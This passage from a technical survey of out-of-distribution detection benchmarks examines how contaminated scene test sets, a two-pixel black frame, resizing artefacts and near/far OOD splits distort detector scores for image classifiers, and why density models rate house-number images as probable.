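| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 47.5 | 87.8 | 17.3 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 38.7 | 89.1 | 12.1 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 49.8 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 74.0 | 70.7 | 57.5 | 83.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Places365 | 63.6 | 76.9 | 0.4 | 99.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | 67.0 | 74.2 | 0.4 | 99.9 |

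For the CIFAR-10 classifier with the plain MSP, Places365 is the hardest set of photographs, and LSUN is noticeably easier. This is probably because Places365 covers airfields, harbours, car parks and stables, where aeroplanes, ships, cars and horses tend to be, while LSUN's rooms and towers seldom contain anything on the CIFAR-10 list. With CIFAR-100, LSUN is harder than Places365. This may be because CIFAR-100 includes bed, couch, table, chair and bridge, and bedrooms almost always contain beds. Hendrycks and colleagues removed digits and look-alike letters from one of the test sets for the house-number classifier, but they describe no such filtering for scenes.

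Even a small overlap can greatly raise this version of FPR95. Suppose that a share $c$ of the test set is really ID. Suppose also that the detector ranks every true outlier below every ID image, and treats the ID pictures in the test set like any others. To catch 95% of the set, it must flag all the true outliers and then a fraction $(c - 0.05)/c$ of the ID pictures. It flags the same fraction of ordinary ID images, so

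$$\mathrm{FPR95} = 1 - \frac{0.05}{c} \qquad \text{for } c > 0.05$$

For an otherwise perfect detector, an overlap of 10% gives an FPR95 of 50%, and an overlap of 20% gives 75%. Overlaps of about 10% and 12% could therefore explain the CIFAR-100 FPR95 values of 49.8% and 57.5% after Outlier Exposure. But overlap can't be the only problem, because the same detector would have an AUROC of $1 - c/2$ at an overlap of $c$, or about 95% and 94%, and the measured values are 86.5% and 83.4%.

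The Tiny ImageNet results look almost too good, because the dataset's 200 classes include dining table, suspension bridge and seashore, which are all common in photographs of scenes. After Outlier Exposure, the detector still catches 95% of either scene set while flagging only 0.4% of Tiny ImageNet images. Unless at most about 5% of the scenes contain objects from Tiny ImageNet's classes, the detector must be rejecting objects such as seashores in Places365 while accepting them in Tiny ImageNet.

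Framing is one possible cue, because Tiny ImageNet crops each photograph around its object and scene photographs usually show a wider view. The FPR95 was still 11.6% on photographs from the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues cropped in the same way where possible.

### Unfamiliar scenes for a classifier of scenes

Hendrycks and colleagues also used Places365 as the in-distribution data. They trained a classifier on it and took outliers from Places69, a set of 69 scene categories that Places365 lacks. The FPR95 was 87.3% with the plain MSP and 87.5% after Outlier Exposure. Random scores would give 95%, so the detector was hardly useful in either case. The AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%.

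Outlier Exposure worked much better on the other photographs in the same test. On house numbers, for example, it reduced the FPR95 from 19.9% to 0.0%. Its auxiliary outliers, from ImageNet-22K, were mostly pictures of objects, animals and plants. Fine-tuning on them can make a scene classifier less confident about a photograph of a dog, but it helps less with an unfamiliar kind of room, which looks much like the rooms in the classifier's training data.

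The same classifier had an FPR95 of 65.3% on ImageNet-1K photographs after Outlier Exposure, down from 86.3%. ImageNet-1K also overlaps with Places365, since both have classes such as library, restaurant and greenhouse. A photograph can show both an object and a place, such as a dog on a beach, so overlap is a problem whether the classifier is trained on objects or on places.

How hard scenes are to detect also depends on the network's task. Zhang and colleagues tried simple detectors on a network that estimates a person's age from a face, using a softmax over the ages 0 to 100. The MSP had an AUROC of 39.7% on scenes from Places, so the network usually assigned higher confidence to a scene than to a face. The energy score reached 63.7%. On textures, the MSP did better than the energy score, with 58.4% against 45.3%.

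### Hay in a hayfield

Much of the literature on classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K uses a benchmark that Huang and Li introduced in 2021 alongside a detector called MOS. Its four test sets are plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN, scenes from Places, and Textures, so the two scene sets make up half of any average over the four. The Places set has 9,822 photographs from 50 categories that Huang and Li chose as "not present" in ImageNet-1K.

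Bitterwolf and colleagues checked that claim by eye. They drew 400 random images from each of 12 OOD test sets, including three of Huang and Li's four, and looked for objects from ImageNet-1K classes. They excluded unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. The last column of the table gives the share of each of the 12 sets that a detector would accept if it rejected every true outlier and 5% of the ID images, the same calculation made earlier for textures.

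| Test set | Contents | ID images | Accepted by an ideal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% | 57% |
| Species | 1,316 species from iNaturalist | 57.0% | 54% |
| SSB-easy | 1,000 classes, distant from ImageNet-1K | 53.4% | 51% |
| SSB-hard | 1,000 classes, close to ImageNet-1K | 41.6% | 40% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K, filtered by class | 38.2% | 36% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 other ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% | 30% |
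| 360OpenSetClasses | 360 classes from a 2010 ImageNet competition | 26.9% | 26% |
| Textures | 47 patterns | 25.6% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 images chosen to mislead a ResNet-50 | 20.2% | 19% |
| Textures, 43 categories | Without four overlapping patterns | 20.0% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 images that people marked as OOD | 4.9% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% | 2% |

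Places has the largest share of images showing an ImageNet-1K class. The percentages imply that about 222 of its 373 clear images did. Even if all the unclear images were OOD, the share would be 55.5%.

Part of the overlap is visible in the category names. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination, and their examples from Places include hayfield (which overlaps with the ImageNet-1K class hay), cornfield (corn) and lagoon (seashore and lakeshore). Images in the "underwater" category mostly show coral reefs and scuba divers, which are both ImageNet-1K classes. The rest of the overlap is incidental, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky, and cannot be identified from category names.

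The two cleanest sets are OpenImage-O and the plants. People judged each image in OpenImage-O. The plants come from a list of species, but a close-up of a plant is unlikely to also show a bicycle or a dog. The other ten sets relied mainly on class names or automatic selection, and at least 20% of the images in each are ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a clean and difficult test set requires a person to check every image, because a program that could do the filtering would already have solved the problem being tested.

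SUN is not in the survey. Its categories are also places, so a similar overlap seems likely, but the share could be quite different for the categories that Huang and Li picked. Even if their SUN photographs contained no ID objects, the ideal detector in the table would accept about 21% of the images on average across the four sets. A detector with a lower average must be rejecting some images of objects that the classifier was trained to recognise.

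#### Whether a distant aeroplane counts

The survey depends on a strict definition that counts an image as ID if even one ID object is visible. Zhang and colleagues instead define the task by labels, so that each image has one true label and the image is OOD if that label is not on the classifier's list. By that rule, a photograph labelled "sky" is OOD even if it shows an aeroplane.

The strict definition is more convincing when the object is easy to see. If the classifier answers "aeroplane" for a photograph that clearly shows one, a detector that blocks the answer does harm. The definition is less convincing when the aeroplane is a speck near the horizon, because few users would want that label for the photograph. Bitterwolf and colleagues would exclude such images too, because a future network may recognise the speck and be penalised for it. This makes sense when building a test set, since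 leaving out a disputed image does little harm. But the 59.5% figure, as a measure of how bad the existing sets are, includes some images on which reasonable people would disagree.

### How a better classifier gets a worse score

A contaminated test set can reverse the order of two detectors, not just add a constant error to every result. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognises the pole, which is an ImageNet-1K class, and its confidence passes the threshold, so the benchmark counts a mistake. The weaker ResNet-50 recognises nothing in the photograph, and the benchmark counts its low confidence as a success.

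Another photograph shows a flying fox hanging in front of some oranges. The animal is OOD, but the oranges are not. The transformer correctly predicts "orange", which is counted as a detection error. ResNet-50 wrongly predicts "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is below the threshold, so the result is counted as a successful detection.

If a detector accepts a share $a$ of the ID pictures in the set and a share $b$ of the true outliers, the benchmark reports

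$$\mathrm{FPR95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

where the threshold keeps 95% of ordinary ID images. Only $b$ measures errors. In this invented example, 60 of 100 scene photographs contain an ID object, about the same proportion as in Places.

| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of 60 images with an ID object | 30 | 54 |
| Accepts, of 40 true outliers | 16 | 8 |
| Reported FPR95 | 46% | 62% |
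| Share of true outliers accepted | 40% | 20% |

The stronger classifier makes half as many real errors but appears much worse. At the measured share of 59.5%, accepting one more percentage point of the ID pictures cancels out a drop of about 1.5 points in errors on true outliers.

#### Scores after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by removing the ID images from their samples and testing a vision transformer again. The FPR95 fell by 19.6 points with the MSP and 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis detector on Places, and by 25.6 and 33.2 points on Species. The Mahalanobis detector gained more than the MSP on all four sets they cleaned, so contamination had made the difference between the two methods look smaller than it was.

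In the formula above, cleaning changes the FPR95 from $ca + (1-c)b$ to $b$, a reduction of $c(a-b)$. On Places, dividing the gains by $c = 0.595$ puts $a - b$ at about 33 points for the MSP and 44 for the Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis detector therefore separated scenes with ImageNet objects from scenes without them more sharply than the MSP did. An OOD detector should make this separation, but the original benchmark penalised the detector for accepting scenes with ImageNet objects.

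These estimates are rough because only about 150 Places images remained after cleaning, but their direction is less doubtful. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors on Species were images containing an ID object.

### A two-pixel black frame

File preparation can also make scene photographs differ from the training images. In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) noticed a black frame two pixels wide around the patches cropped from LSUN and Tiny ImageNet in the test sets that Liang and colleagues had published with ODIN. Techapanurak and colleagues were not sure whether the frame was intentional. Many papers had already used the files.

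A two-pixel frame inside a 32-by-32-pixel picture covers 240 of its 1,024 pixels, or 23%. If the frame were added around the outside, it would make up 21% of the enlarged image. A detector could flag these patches by their border alone, whatever scene they came from.

Techapanurak and colleagues removed the frame and tested four detectors on the images with and without it. Their own detector uses a network trained to compute each logit as the cosine between the features and a class vector, multiplied by a scale that the network predicts for each image. The score is the largest cosine. The table gives mean AUROCs over five trained Wide ResNets. Its last column is for LSUN photographs that Liang and colleagues shrank whole instead of cropping.

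| Classifier | Detector | LSUN crops with frame | LSUN crops without frame | LSUN resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 95.4 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| | ODIN | 97.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| | Mahalanobis | 92.7 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| | Scaled cosine | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 81.9 | 79.2 | 78.0 |
| | ODIN | 91.8 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| | Mahalanobis | 80.5 | 91.1 | 97.8 |
| | Scaled cosine | 96.1 | 94.9 | 95.2 |

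Techapanurak and colleagues expected the frame to make detection easier, and it did for three of the four detectors. Across both network designs and both kinds of crop, the frame raised MSP's AUROC by 2 to 4 points and ODIN's by 2 to 7. Their own detector gained at most 1.2 points.

The Mahalanobis detector, however, did worse with the frame in seven of eight comparisons. Removing the frame moves it from last place to second on both classifiers in the table, so the framed results alone would have misled readers about this detector.

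The cause is uncertain. The black border makes about a fifth of the image blank, which may matter because the Mahalanobis detector also accepts blank images on some networks. Alternatively, the dark edges may resemble those in the training images, since CIFAR training commonly shifts pictures by a few pixels and fills the gap with a plain colour. Neither explanation accounts for the exception, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, on which the border raised the Mahalanobis AUROC for LSUN crops from 85.4% to 91.7%.

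#### An explanation that the frame undermines

The frame also casts doubt on an earlier explanation of why crops are easier to detect than whole scenes. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN accepted 17.6% of the LSUN crops and 44.0% of the resized LSUN photographs at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. Liang and colleagues suggested that this was because a crop shows only local detail, whereas a resized photograph has an overall composition, like the images in CIFAR-100.

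They supported this with a measure of distance between sets of images, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For CIFAR images $v$ and outliers $w$, with each bar standing for an average over pairs, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(v,v')} + \overline{k(w,w')} - 2\,\overline{k(v,w)}, \qquad k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The kernel $k$ is close to 1 for two nearly identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The MMD is therefore large when images resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. The crops were further from CIFAR-100 by this measure than the resized photographs.

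A shared black frame increases the MMD regardless of what the scene shows, because it makes the crops more similar to each other and less similar to CIFAR images. If pixel values in photographs have a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the expected squared difference at a border position is 0.125 between two ordinary photographs, 0.31 between an ordinary photograph and a framed one, and zero between two framed ones.

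On CIFAR-100, both the MSP and ODIN have a higher AUROC on the framed crops than on the resized photographs. In the corrected files, which have no frame, that advantage shrinks to about one point or less with the Wide ResNet. With the DenseNet, the MSP's AUROCs on the two sets are 78.5% and 78.4%, and ODIN does slightly better on the resized photographs. Most of the effect of cropping therefore seems to come from the frame. A similar frame probably also raised ODIN's best-known result, on patches from Tiny ImageNet.

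### Traces of resizing

In a 2020 paper on a detector called CSI, Tack and colleagues reported that the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images contained processing artefacts, and they issued corrected versions. Zhang and colleagues describe the artefacts as obvious and say they make detection trivial.

As with textures, the result depends heavily on whether the program averages neighbouring pixels or keeps only pixels at regular intervals. If it keeps one pixel in eight, neighbouring pixels in the small picture differ more than they would in a normal photograph, and smooth edges become jagged. A detector that responds to fine detail could then flag a kitchen photograph shrunk this way as out-of-distribution, even if it would accept one shrunk by averaging.

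Techapanurak and colleagues' results fit that suspicion. Their Mahalanobis detector combines several network layers, including early ones that respond to fine detail. On Liang and colleagues' resized LSUN, iSUN and Tiny ImageNet files, its AUROC was between 96.8% and 99.4% for every network. On Food-101, food photographs that Techapanurak and colleagues shrank themselves, its AUROC was between 67.1% and 91.2%.

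The MSP results for the CIFAR-100 classifiers suggest that food is no harder to detect than scenes. With the DenseNet, the MSP had an AUROC of 78.4% on resized LSUN and 84.4% on food, while the Mahalanobis detector had 97.0% and 67.1%. Something in the LSUN files helped the Mahalanobis detector and not the MSP. Artefacts are a plausible cause, but comparing the same scenes with and without them would provide better evidence than comparing scenes with food.

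### Scenes in later benchmarks

OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, excludes the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files because of their artefacts. It keeps Places365 as a test for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but removes 1,305 images that overlap with CIFAR classes. If those images came from the Places365 validation set of 36,500 images, they are 3.6% of it. That seems low for CIFAR-100, which has classes for forests, mountains, seas, roads, houses and beds, so some overlap may remain.

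Zhang and colleagues class Places365, like textures, as far-OOD for CIFAR. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they class CIFAR-100 as near-OOD, meaning that it is more similar to the training classes. In 2018, the plain MSP detected both sets about equally well, with AUROCs of 87.8% on Places365 and 87.9% on CIFAR-100. Outlier Exposure raised the AUROCs to 96.2% and 93.3%, which fits the grouping better.

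For ImageNet-1K, OpenOOD v1.5 has no scene dataset. It keeps the plants and textures from Huang and Li's four sets, drops Places and SUN, and adds OpenImage-O, SSB-hard and NINCO, a collection that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked image by image. Contamination can't have been the only criterion for choosing the sets, since 41.6% of the surveyed SSB-hard images were in-distribution. NINCO still includes a few scenes, because three of its 64 classes come from Places.

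## House numbers and other object classes

The outliers closest to a classifier's task are photographs of other objects. Ideally, they come from the same kind of source as the training images, show one main object in the same way, and differ only in the object's class. A detector then can't use static, blank areas or missing outlines to identify them. Researchers commonly test CIFAR-10 classifiers on house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-100, and ImageNet classifiers on the newer NINCO. CIFAR-100 and NINCO come close to the ideal, but house numbers differ from CIFAR images in more than their subject.

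### House numbers and CIFAR-100

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 26,032 test photographs of digits on buildings. They are 32 by 32 pixels, like CIFAR images, so they need no resizing, and they rarely show an animal or a vehicle. However, a typical picture shows a digit on a plain wall, with few colours and little detail. Zhang and colleagues list SVHN among the sets that differ from CIFAR in low-level statistics as well as in meaning.

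CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so their pictures look similar. They share no classes, but some of their classes are closely related. For example, CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks. If a CIFAR-10 classifier confidently labels a pickup truck as a truck, the test counts this as an error, though few users would mind.

Hendrycks and colleagues obtained these results in their 2018 experiment. FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that the detector falsely flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. Chars74K is a set of photographed letters.

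| Classifier | Outliers | MSP: FPR95 | MSP: AUROC | With Outlier Exposure: FPR95 | With Outlier Exposure: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 28.8 | 91.8 | 4.8 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5 | 87.9 | 28.0 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 69.3 | 71.4 | 42.9 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 75.4 | 62.1 | 75.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 52.3 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 99.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 67.3 | 72.8 | 11.6 | 97.9 |
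| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 6.0 | 98.0 | 0.1 | 100 |
| SVHN | Chars74K | 6.4 | 97.9 | 0.1 | 100 |

With Outlier Exposure, the CIFAR-10 classifier detected house numbers as out-of-distribution almost perfectly, and CIFAR-100 became the hardest of its eight test sets. The method hardly helped the CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) fell slightly, from 34.3% to 32.6%.

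The two directions differ, probably because of the class lists. Most CIFAR-10 classes have a similar class in CIFAR-100. For example, dogs resemble wolves and foxes, cats resemble tigers and leopards, and trucks resemble buses and pickups. But many CIFAR-100 classes, such as apples, clocks and mushrooms, resemble nothing in CIFAR-10. To reject dogs while accepting wolves, a network needs to make a fine distinction that it seldom learns from random web photographs.

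Training on closely related outliers helps only if they are varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ten CIFAR-100 classes as the auxiliary outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUPR was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. The much larger collection of web images gave 90.5%. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10 as its only outliers hardly improved on the baseline.

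Out-of-distribution images that resemble the training classes are not always hard to detect. To a person, letters look much more like digits than frogs do, but the house-number classifier detected letters and CIFAR-10 photographs as out-of-distribution about equally well. A digit classifier needs to recognize only a few shapes, and most letters apparently match none of them.

Larger pretrained networks have since beaten the CIFAR scores. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) cite a vision transformer with an AUROC of over 99.5% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and about 96% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. They consider such pairs saturated, meaning that scores are too close to perfect to separate good detectors from better ones. Pretraining also makes it harder to say which classes are unfamiliar to a network, since a large collection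 of pretraining photographs probably includes many dogs and trucks.

### Sixty-four classes that ImageNet lacks

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to test ImageNet-1K classifiers without the ID contamination found in most older sets. It has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. More than half of the classes are species of animals, plants or fungi, and others are dishes, household objects and a few scenes.

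They first decided whether each class was absent from ImageNet-1K, reading the ImageNet class names as broadly as possible. For example, the names for ImageNet's orangutan class include both the scientific name of the Bornean species and the general word "orangutan", so a Sumatran orangutan could not count as an outlier. The northern elephant seal could, because none of the names for ImageNet's sea lion class cover it.

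Bitterwolf and colleagues then checked every image and removed any that showed even part of an ImageNet object, along with doubtful cases. Because a person can't keep a thousand classes in mind, the screen also showed the five that a vision transformer ranked most likely. This may have left a slight bias, because people were more likely to miss a small object that the transformer had failed to recognize. The researchers also chose varied and difficult classes, so a detector's average result on NINCO doesn't estimate how often it would fail in use.

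The Mahalanobis distance on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K had the lowest average error of any detector on NINCO, but it still accepted most images in some classes. The table gives the share of images it accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

| NINCO class | ImageNet class it is confused with | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
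| Donut | Bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

The detector accepts fur seals about as often as it accepts ImageNet photographs, so it is useless for this class. The images do contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions. A ViT that classifies into the 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21K, which include fur seals, labels 92% of them as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. This weakens the objection that the test is unfair because the network was trained on sea lions but never learned the boundary of that class, and because many people would also call a fur seal a sea lion. The objection is even weaker for donuts, which most people can tell from bagels.

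On the same ViT, using the largest logit as the score gives a lower average error than the MSP, but mainly because it does better on the easier classes. On the hardest classes the two scores are about equally bad. Bitterwolf and colleagues also checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped mainly with the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K already covered. They found no clear sign of this, which weakens the suspicion that pretrained networks do well only because their pretraining data included the outlier classes.

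#### The same photographs with a shorter class list

Whether an outlier is near or far depends on the classifier's list of classes. A donut is a difficult outlier when "bagel" is on the list and probably an easy one otherwise. Liang, Hou and colleagues tested the same CLIP network on the same NINCO outliers with two lists of class phrases. With all thousand ImageNet classes, the highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 73.6%, and the detector accepted 79.7% of the outliers at the 95% threshold. With a list of 100 ImageNet classes, the AUROC was 89.8% and the detector accepted 50.0%.

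In the same comparison, LogitGap raised the AUROC to 76.5% with the long list and 91.1% with the short one. The best result with the long list was 80.9%, from LogitGap combined with a method that adapts CLIP's phrases using one labelled photograph per class.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, divides its test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD and reports an average for each group. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SSB-hard contains 49,000 photographs from 980 ImageNet-21K classes.

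| Classifier trained on | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist plants, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlapped with CIFAR classes. They set aside another 1,000 pictures, from 20 categories, for tuning detectors, so that nobody has to tune on the test images.

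Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by content, but sorted the ImageNet sets by how well detectors did on them. Near-OOD sets are therefore harder than far-OOD sets on ImageNet partly because of how they were sorted.

The next table gives the mean AUROC for each group, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The CIFAR figures are averages over three training runs.

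| Detector | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far | ImageNet-1K: near | ImageNet-1K: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | not tested | not tested |

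On CIFAR-100, the "near" and "far" labels do not match the difficulty for every detector. The MSP, the energy score and Outlier Exposure do better on the near sets than on the far ones, while Mahalanobis and ViM do worse on the near sets. The far sets differ from CIFAR-100 in texture and detail, and a detector that measures features can use these differences even if the class probabilities look ordinary.

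On ImageNet-1K, newer detectors have improved much more on far-OOD sets than on near-OOD sets. ASH, which sets most activations in a late layer to zero before computing a score, raises the far-OOD average from the MSP's 85.2% to 95.7%, but the near-OOD average only from 76.0% to 78.2%. ViM gains 7 points on the far-OOD average but loses 4 on the near-OOD average. The best near-OOD result among the methods compared was 82.2%, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training picture.

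Part of the remaining near-OOD error comes from ID images in SSB-hard. If 41.6% of the set is ID, as measured, an otherwise perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 79% on it. Even with a perfect score on NINCO, the detector's near-OOD average would be only about 90%.

#### Scores for each set in 2025

Liang, Hou and colleagues published separate scores for each set with a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives AUROCs, without the textures and scenes.

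| Detector | CIFAR-100 (near) | Tiny ImageNet (near) | MNIST (far) | SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.2 | 88.9 | 92.6 | 91.5 |
| Energy | 86.4 | 88.8 | 94.3 | 91.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.6 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| LogitGap | 88.0 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 92.1 |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.8 | 99.3 | 90.6 | 99.7 |

The first four detectors' results match OpenOOD's division, but those of Outlier Exposure do not. It detects Tiny ImageNet almost perfectly but does worse than plain MSP on handwritten digits. OpenOOD's auxiliary outliers are photographs from 597 other ImageNet classes, which look like Tiny ImageNet and nothing like MNIST. If Liang, Hou and colleagues followed the same training protocol, that would explain both results. Zhang and colleagues also conclude from their own figures that training outliers help mainly with similar test outliers.

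Liang, Hou and colleagues probably took some of these scores from OpenOOD v1.5 instead of measuring them. The paper names a ResNet-50, but the averages of its MSP, energy and Mahalanobis rows match OpenOOD's ResNet-18 figures to two decimal places. If the scores did come from OpenOOD, the accompanying FPR95 values, including those for textures and scenes, may also follow OpenOOD's convention, which treats outliers as the positives, although the paper defines the opposite. The AUROCs are the same under either convention.

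### Looking alike and meaning the same

Mukhoti and colleagues object that "near" and "far" are poorly defined because they aren't based on a measure of distance that is independent of the model. They propose separating perceptual similarity, which is how much two images look alike, from semantic similarity, which is how closely related the things they show are.

| | Shows a training class | Shows something else |
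|---|---|---|
| Looks like the training images | In-distribution | Near OOD |
| Looks different | Shifted | Far OOD |

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a heavily blurred frog is a shifted input, a wolf from CIFAR-100 is near out-of-distribution, and a house number from SVHN is far out-of-distribution. Mukhoti and colleagues support the near and far labels with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network computes for two sets of images. The FID between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is larger than the FID between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

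Testing with shifted images of known classes exposes a weakness that ordinary tests miss. If frogs are a known class, a detector of unknown classes should accept even a blurred photograph of a frog. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by adding corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and newly collected photographs of the same classes to the ID side. The MSP's near-OOD average fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and its far-OOD average from 85.2% to 72.3%, because the classifier often had low confidence on unusual pictures of known classes. The fall is partly due to the classifier's errors. It labelled only 54% of this wider set of ID images correctly, and low confidence is reasonable where the label is wrong.

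#### Generating near outliers

Mukhoti and colleagues also measured the two similarities numerically so they could generate outliers from the training images alone. They measured perceptual similarity by comparing the activations of two images layer by layer in a standard network. A small difference means the images look alike.

For the semantic side they use an ensemble of $T$ separately trained classifiers and measure how much the members disagree:

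$$I(x) = H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x)\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big[p_t(x)\big]$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from classifier $t$, and the entropy $H$ is large when probability is spread over many classes. Suppose we have two classifiers and two classes. If both classifiers give 50% to each class, both terms are 1 bit and the difference is 0. If one classifier is certain of the first class and the other of the second, the average is still 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each classifier's own entropy is 0, so the difference is 1 bit. Mukhoti and colleagues treat such disagreement as a sign that the image belongs to none of the classes.

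They then trained an image generator to make pictures that look like the training images but on which the ensemble disagrees. They kept only the pictures with moderate disagreement, because too little suggests a known class and too much suggests an image unlike anything in the training set.

With a ViT-B/16 ImageNet classifier, the MSP had an AUROC of 75.7% on these images, compared with 82.1% on ImageNet-O, 90.2% on textures and 90.8% on OpenImage-O. Only the Species set was harder, at 59.8%, but that comparison is doubtful. Bitterwolf and colleagues found 57% contamination in Species, and at that level a detector that made no real mistakes would reach only about 72%.

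The method avoids the work of collecting outliers, but it doesn't produce images of new kinds of object, such as fur seals. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, the generated pictures contain patches of the original classes in an odd order, so that no object is recognisable. They resemble the training images in their details but lack the whole objects that make CIFAR-100 and NINCO difficult. The definition also still depends on models, since it uses one network to assess appearance and an ensemble to assess meaning.

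### House numbers and a density model

The order of the test sets by difficulty can change completely with another kind of detector, such as the density model PixelCNN++, which Hendrycks and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without class labels. All values are AUROCs, and the last column gives those for the MSP of their CIFAR-10 classifier on the same sets.

| Outliers | PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++ with Outlier Exposure | Classifier's MSP |
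|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 94.7 |
| Rademacher noise | 44.2 | 56.5 | 79.9 |
| Blobs | 93.2 | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Textures | 69.4 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| SVHN | 15.8 | 75.8 | 91.8 |
| Places365 | 74.8 | 89.3 | 87.8 |
| LSUN | 76.4 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4 | 68.5 | 87.9 |

The classifier detects house numbers more easily than any other photographic outliers. They are by far the hardest outliers for the density model, which assigns a house number a higher probability than a CIFAR-10 photograph about five times in six. The density model is also trained without labels, so little in its training would make it assign a lower probability to a wolf from CIFAR-100 than to a dog from CIFAR-10.

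#### Why plain images are probable

Because PixelCNN++ predicts each value from those before it, the probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions, and its cost in bits is a sum:

$$-\log_2 p(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{3072} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A value that the model predicts confidently and correctly costs little. If the model's errors roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$ brightness levels, out of 256, a value costs on average about

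$$\log_2\big(s\sqrt{2\pi e}\big) \approx \log_2 s + 2.05 \text{ bits}$$

That is 4.05 bits when $s = 4$ and 3.05 bits when $s = 2$. Halving the error saves one bit per value, or 3,072 bits for the image, which makes the image $2^{3072}$ times as probable.

CIFAR-10 contains plenty of sky, water and plain backgrounds, so the model has learned to predict smooth areas, such as the wall around a house number, with small errors. The digit is unfamiliar, but it raises the loss mainly along its outline, and the smooth wall lowers the loss by more than that.

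A model trained on images of animals and vehicles can assign higher probability to house numbers than to the images it was trained on, even though it would hardly ever generate a house number. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it. Sequences with about 600 heads are individually less probable, but there are vastly more of them. A house number is like a sequence with too many heads, so a detector that flags only improbable images will accept it.

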